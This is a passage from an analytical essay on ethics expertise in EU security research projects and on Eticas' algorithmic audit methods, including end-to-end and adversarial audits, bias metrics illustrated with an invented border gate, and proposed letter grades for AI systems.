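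Breyer also cites a 2020 study in which Novitzky and colleagues analysed 13,644 Horizon 2020 projects. They concluded that competing agendas had led to compromises and that the programme had failed to integrate societal values consistently. This suggests a third possibility, that nobody planned weak oversight but aims such as economic growth kept taking priority.

*Research and innovation for a responsible EU security policy* presented the opposing side of the debate on about:intel on 19 May 2021. It started from the premise that Europe cannot rely on technologies developed elsewhere. This has some merit, because if European police and border forces are going to buy such tools anyway, the EU has more influence over the ones it funds, and a foreign supplier may have no ethics partner. But Galdon-Clavell was not asking the EU to give up security research, and the EU could review topics and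 still fund a great deal of it. European funding also does not guarantee European control. Breyer writes that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University, a partner in iBorderCtrl, patented the lie detection technology and sell it through a company.

### Can ethics experts do harm by taking part?

A more personal objection to Galdon-Clavell's position comes from people who have done similar work. Leese, Lidén and Nikolova (2019), in *A Fool's Errand*, an article on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), draw on their experience as ethics experts in EU security projects. They describe a "dirty hands" dilemma, in which an expert can either join a project to reduce the harm or stay away to avoid being co-opted. Those who join may end up "legitimizing projects through their very participation" while changing nothing.

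They argue that certain conditions must be in place before an ethicist can offer real criticism, not that everyone should stay away. They base these conditions on the obstacles they met, which were power, communication, conflicting interests and flawed expectations. Eticas faced at least two of these obstacles, since it had no veto and shared its grants with the developers. Galdon-Clavell's work for the Commission added another possible conflict of interest.

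She did better on communication, because she published her criticisms under her own name. In the iBorderCtrl project, by contrast, REA withheld the ethics reports. The public could learn that an ethics adviser had been involved but not what the adviser thought, and that kind of secrecy makes it easier to present an expert's involvement as approval.

The order of events she described in 2021 is easy to check against official documents, but a sceptic might still find her argument convenient. She called the ethics review "a robust mechanism" and blamed the choice of topics, which happens before ethics partners or reviewers start work. Her remedy would also create more work for ethics experts. A stronger criticism is that she did not discuss whether ethics partners might make an undesirable project look respectable.

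Eticas also continued this kind of work in popAI, which began six months after her article appeared. That is consistent with wanting to reform the system from inside. De Marco (2021) argued in *Ethics in surveillance research*, the last contribution to the about:intel debate, that a democratic culture is the key to ethical research on surveillance. Like Galdon-Clavell, she works on European projects, where she regularly leads legal work packages. At least two of the four contributions to the debate therefore came from people who earned part of their living from the projects under discussion.

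## The algorithmic audit method compared with the earlier impact assessments

Galdon-Clavell asked the Commission to review research topics before any project existed. Less than two years later, she finished a method for inspecting existing systems. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) calls it an end-to-end socio-technical audit. The auditor follows a system from its training data to the decisions people make with its output, and studies both the code and the organisation using the system.

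She submitted the checklist in January 2023 to a programme in which outside experts write reports for the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Board published it in June 2024 but does not necessarily share her views. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing*, the Spanish authority initiated the project to help regulators judge whether AI systems comply with EU data protection law.

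### The steps of an audit

An end-to-end audit is a series of exchanges between the auditor and the developers:

1. The developers fill in a model card, a form covering the system's purpose, data, method, results for different groups and ways to challenge a decision. The auditor notes which supporting documents exist, such as a data protection impact assessment or an ethics approval.
2. The auditor draws a system map, which places the trained model inside the wider technology and the human process around it. In a passport gate, the model compares two faces, the technology includes the camera and doors, and the process includes the guard who deals with a rejected traveller.
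3. The auditor looks for moments and sources of bias, meaning the points where unfairness can enter and its possible causes.
4. The auditor tests for bias. This involves defining the groups at risk, comparing the system's output with correct answers, checking whether the training data represents the people the system will meet, and calculating measures of fairness.
5. For high-risk systems in particular, the auditor may add an adversarial audit once the system is in use, partly to check that the developers' information was complete and accurate.
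6. The auditor writes an internal report with proposed fixes and a public report, which includes a plan for follow-up audits.

The third step has eight moments, beginning with the passage from the world to data and ending with the passage from decisions back to the world. At a passport gate, for example, the developers may have trained the face matcher on too few older people. A guard may then trust a false alarm because it came from a machine (automation bias). If rejected travellers start avoiding the gates, later data will contain fewer people like them. Because a model can perform very well in the laboratory and still cause harm in use, Galdon Clavell puts most of the effort into what happens before and after the model's calculation.

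### Auditing without permission: VioGén

An end-to-end audit is possible only if the system's owner agrees to it or is obliged to accept it. For other cases, Eticas published the *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* in 2023. It describes seven techniques for outsiders, including automated collection of a website's results, tests with volunteers, interviews with the people affected, and the use of fake accounts. In an audit of TikTok, Eticas trained nine fake accounts to show different attitudes to migration and recorded the videos that the platform recommended to each.

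The guide's first case study is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how much danger a woman faces after she reports gender-based violence. The result determines what protection she gets. Eticas proposed an internal audit to Spain's interior ministry and asked for information, but the ministry did not act on the request. Eticas then used a public record of women killed by their partners to compare VioGén's risk scores with what happened. It also hired a representative of the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors, to interview 31 women who had been through the system.

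Eticas found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and concluded that VioGén adapts its risk levels to limited police resources. Eticas also found that police officers raised the system's score in only 5% of cases, and that having no children strongly affected the system's assessment of extreme risk.

The homicide record includes only women who were killed, so it can show where VioGén dangerously underestimated the risk but not how often it overestimated it. The one-in-seven figure shows that protection was scarce, but does not by itself prove that the scores were adjusted to police resources. The guide acknowledges that adversarial audits cannot be comprehensive or conclusive. They are meant to find instances of harm and help regulators and the public ask better questions.

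### An invented border gate

A made-up example shows what bias testing can add to the earlier assessments. Suppose 10,000 travellers use a gate and all of them are entitled to cross. The gate wrongly rejects 240 of them, or 2.4%, but the errors are unevenly spread:

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 9,000 | 1,000 | |
| Wrongly rejected | 180 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 3 |
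| Accepted | 8,820 (98%) | 940 (94%) | about 0.96 |

Galdon Clavell suggests starting with two measures, the risk difference (p1 − p2) and the risk ratio (p1/p2), where p1 and p2 are the rates for two groups. She doesn't specify which outcome to count, and in this example how unequal the groups appear depends on that choice. Members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to be wrongly rejected, but their acceptance rate is 96% of group A's, which seems close to equal.

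Both ratios are correct, but when a gate accepts nearly everyone, the acceptance ratio stays close to 1 even if one group suffers far more errors. With wrongful rejection rates of 1% and 10%, it would still be about 0.91. An auditor should compare rejections because wrongful rejection is the harm here. The risk difference also helps by showing the scale of the problem, which is 4 percentage points, or 40 extra rejections per 1,000 travellers in group B. The rejection ratio would also be 3 if the rates were 0.02% and 0.06%, but far fewer people would be affected.

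The overall error rate can be misleading too. If the developers cut group A's rate to 1% and left group B's unchanged, total rejections would fall from 240 to 150, but group B would now be six times as likely as group A to be rejected.

The ethics questions in ABC4EU would have prompted someone to ask about equal access, and its survey could have shown whether travellers liked the gate, but neither would reliably have measured a gap like this one. With the same mix of travellers, about 22 of the 217 surveys from the final pilots would have come from group B, and the gate would have wrongly rejected only one or two of those people.

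An auditor could detect the pattern in the gate's records only if the records showed which group each traveller belonged to. Eticas ran into this problem when it audited REM!X, a prototype wellbeing app from Alpha Health, part of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues (2020) report in *Ethics Audit* that the developers removed data such as gender, age and location, partly on Eticas' advice. This was good data management, one of the four earlier concerns, and it protected users' privacy. But it also made it very difficult to test the algorithm for bias, the new concern.

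One solution is to recruit volunteers who disclose the relevant characteristic only for the test. Eticas planned to do this for an insurer's face-analysis tool, with 20 people who had Down syndrome and 20 who did not, although groups that small can reveal only large differences.

### How the methods differ

| | Assessment in ABC4EU | End-to-end audit | Adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | From the first year, through design and pilots | On an existing system, with follow-ups | After the system is in use |
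| Access | As a consortium member | Through the developers | Without the developers' help |
| Evidence | Law, published research, surveys, observation | Documents, interviews, data, tests by group | Public records, observed outputs, fieldwork |
| People consulted | Travellers in trials, guards, civil society | Mainly developers, sometimes users | Affected people, often through civil society groups |
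| Power | Advice, no veto | Advice, monitoring of fixes, a public report | Publicity and recommendations |

In practice, the difference in timing is less clear. Eticas' *Auditing algorithms*, a web page that quotes its 2021 *Guide to Algorithmic Auditing*, states that audits can take place before, during or after development. The REM!X audit took place largely in 2019, while the developers were still changing the app, so it was much like an assessment inside a project.

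The audit's influence is also much better documented. Martín Zamorano and colleagues list their recommendations and what became of each. Alpha Health removed the gender, light and location data. It did not add an explanation of the algorithm to REM!X's privacy policy, although it applied the lesson to another app. It left tests for addictiveness to future products. There is no comparable list for ABC4EU. But Alpha Health had committed to a yearly external audit and could change its own app, while the ABC4EU team had to persuade a large consortium.

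Galdon Clavell notes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions and monitor how developers carry them out. That gives them more influence, but they may then be judging their own advice. An auditor hired by the developer also has an incentive to keep the client happy, a conflict of interest much like an ethics partner's.

Galdon-Clavell writes that audits should always result in a public document, a clear improvement that would rule out the secrecy around iBorderCtrl's ethics reports. The end-to-end audit may be weaker on consultation. Eticas surveyed travellers itself in ABC4EU, but under the checklist the auditor contacts users only "in some cases" and otherwise checks whether the system's owner consulted them.

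### What happened to desirability

Like the earlier assessments, the audit includes questions about desirability, and Galdon Clavell writes that a system should not pass unless its owner has dealt with its impact and proportionality. For the checklist's section on necessity, an inspector looks for evidence that the owner compared AI with other options, considered better-tested tools that pose fewer risks to people's rights, and recorded the reasons for abandoning the old way of working.

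These questions are demanding for a passport gate, because an airport would need to produce a comparison with staffed desks, and many might not have one. But the inspector mainly checks whether somebody else made the comparison, so a weak one could be enough.

Galdon-Clavell acknowledges that because an audit starts with an existing system, it "does not prompt a reflection on whether a system should exist". An auditor can still discover that nobody ever justified a gate, but only after the airport has bought it. She had criticised the funder's ethics review for coming too late, and an audit comes even later.

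Eticas' adversarial guide partly addresses this by including "techno-solutionist bias", which Eticas defines as failing to consider "no-tech or low-tech options", assess proportionality or consider social and environmental issues before deciding to develop or use a system. The checklist also names this bias, so an auditor can officially record that nobody considered a low-tech option such as an extra desk. The bias is unusual because the obvious remedy for a system that was unnecessary from the start is to withdraw it, whereas developers can often reduce other biases with better data or a different model.

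On the web page about its 2021 guide, Eticas uses the word more narrowly, with a system's "social desirability" depending on whether it complies with the law, limits undesired effects and fulfils the purpose it was designed for. This takes the purpose for granted, so a lawful, fair and reliable gate would count as desirable even if a staffed desk could do the same job for less money.

### Did the audits grow out of the projects?

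Neither the checklist nor the adversarial guide credits Galdon-Clavell's work on EU security projects as a source for the audit. In the guide, Eticas says it based its method on its own audits and a review of earlier ones by others. Two of its case studies, on YouTube and TikTok, belonged to an EU co-funded project about migrants in the media, so an EU project outside security research did contribute to the adversarial method.

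In a companion document, *Proposal for AI leaflets*, Galdon Clavell (2023) proposes a public information sheet for AI systems, with nearly the same fields as the checklist's model card. She traces the sheet to her work for the Spanish data protection authority and labour ministry, to the leaflets in medicine packets, and to the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues had developed at Google. For the bias tests, she refers auditors to definitions of fairness collected by Verma and Rubin, which, like the sheet's origins, come from outside the security projects.

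The REM!X audit is the best evidence of a connection between the audit method and the earlier impact assessments. Martín Zamorano and colleagues analysed the app under the headings of ethics, desirability, acceptability and data management, the same four that Galdon Clavell and Frowd used in writing about ABC4EU in 2015. They began the desirability section with "the very need for REM!X". They say only that the choice of headings was "based on our experience". Since Galdon-Clavell co-wrote both texts and Eticas had worked on ABC4EU in between, that experience very probably included ABC4EU, though Eticas may also have used the headings in commercial work.

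A year later, Eticas changed the four headings in its *Koa Health Apps Ethics Audit* (2021), which covers two apps from the company that grew out of Alpha Health. The audit adds algorithmic fairness to desirability, acceptability and data management, and reviews ethics separately. The 2023 checklist no longer has desirability as a main heading, and its steps follow the life of an algorithm.

Other similarities are weak evidence that the audit method came from the earlier assessments. ABC4EU's "impact maps" linked the functions of a gate to people's rights, whereas the audit's system map shows how a model fits into a decision. Training for developers, consultation and attention to vulnerable groups are common in this field. The documents support the limited claim that Eticas carried its four questions from the project work into its early audits, and then combined them with techniques from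 machine learning and data protection.

### Grades on a leaflet

Eticas has since tried to make audit results easier to compare. The idea of a letter grade goes back to *Proposal for Algo-scores* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), which modelled it on the EU's energy labels for appliances. AI has no agreed unit like the watt, so developers would earn better grades by completing certain tasks and documents. Galdon Clavell rejected the approach of Nutri-Score, the food label, because it lets good ingredients make up for bad ones.

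Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft dated 12 March, combines the leaflet with grades from A to E. It covers five dimensions: fairness, reliability, privacy and confidentiality, security and misuse, and governance. Each check receives a severity score from 0 to 5, based on a measurement, a count of verifiable facts or the auditor's judgement. Fixed rules turn these scores into a grade. For instance, a single 5 means a D at best, and an E if at least half of the checks score 3 or more.

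The grade still depends heavily on the choice of measure, as the invented border gate shows. Suppose an auditor makes five fairness checks on the gate in use, and four of them score 0 or 1. The fifth compares the two groups, and the auditor sets the lowest acceptable ratio at 0.8. If the auditor compares acceptances, the ratio is 0.96 and the gate gets an A. If the auditor compares wrongful rejections, group A's rate is only a third of group B's, which could score a 5 and make the grade a D.

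For automated decision systems, the draft then averages the grades for the data, the model and the system in use. If the data and the model each got an A, the D for the system in use would bring the average to a B, but another rule caps the overall grade at C when any stage has a D or E. The overall fairness grade would therefore indicate "moderate issues", although readers could still see the D among the grades for each stage. This is a milder version of the compensation that Galdon-Clavell had objected to in Nutri-Score.

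Eticas's December 2025 audit of Career Scoops, a careers chatbot for schools, is an example of the same difficulty. The audit found no significant differences in the tone of the chatbot's answers by gender, age or location, but the auditors had not compared which careers it recommended to each group. Eticas now proposes to test the chatbot with student profiles that are identical except for gender or race, which would show whether it steers girls towards nursing or boys towards engineering.

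Eticas also hopes to replace judgements with counts, and counts with automated measurements, as the method develops. This would make the grades more consistent, but it is hard to measure in this way whether an airport needs a gate at all. Desirability is not one of the five dimensions. At most, a proportionality assessment might count as one of the documents required under governance.
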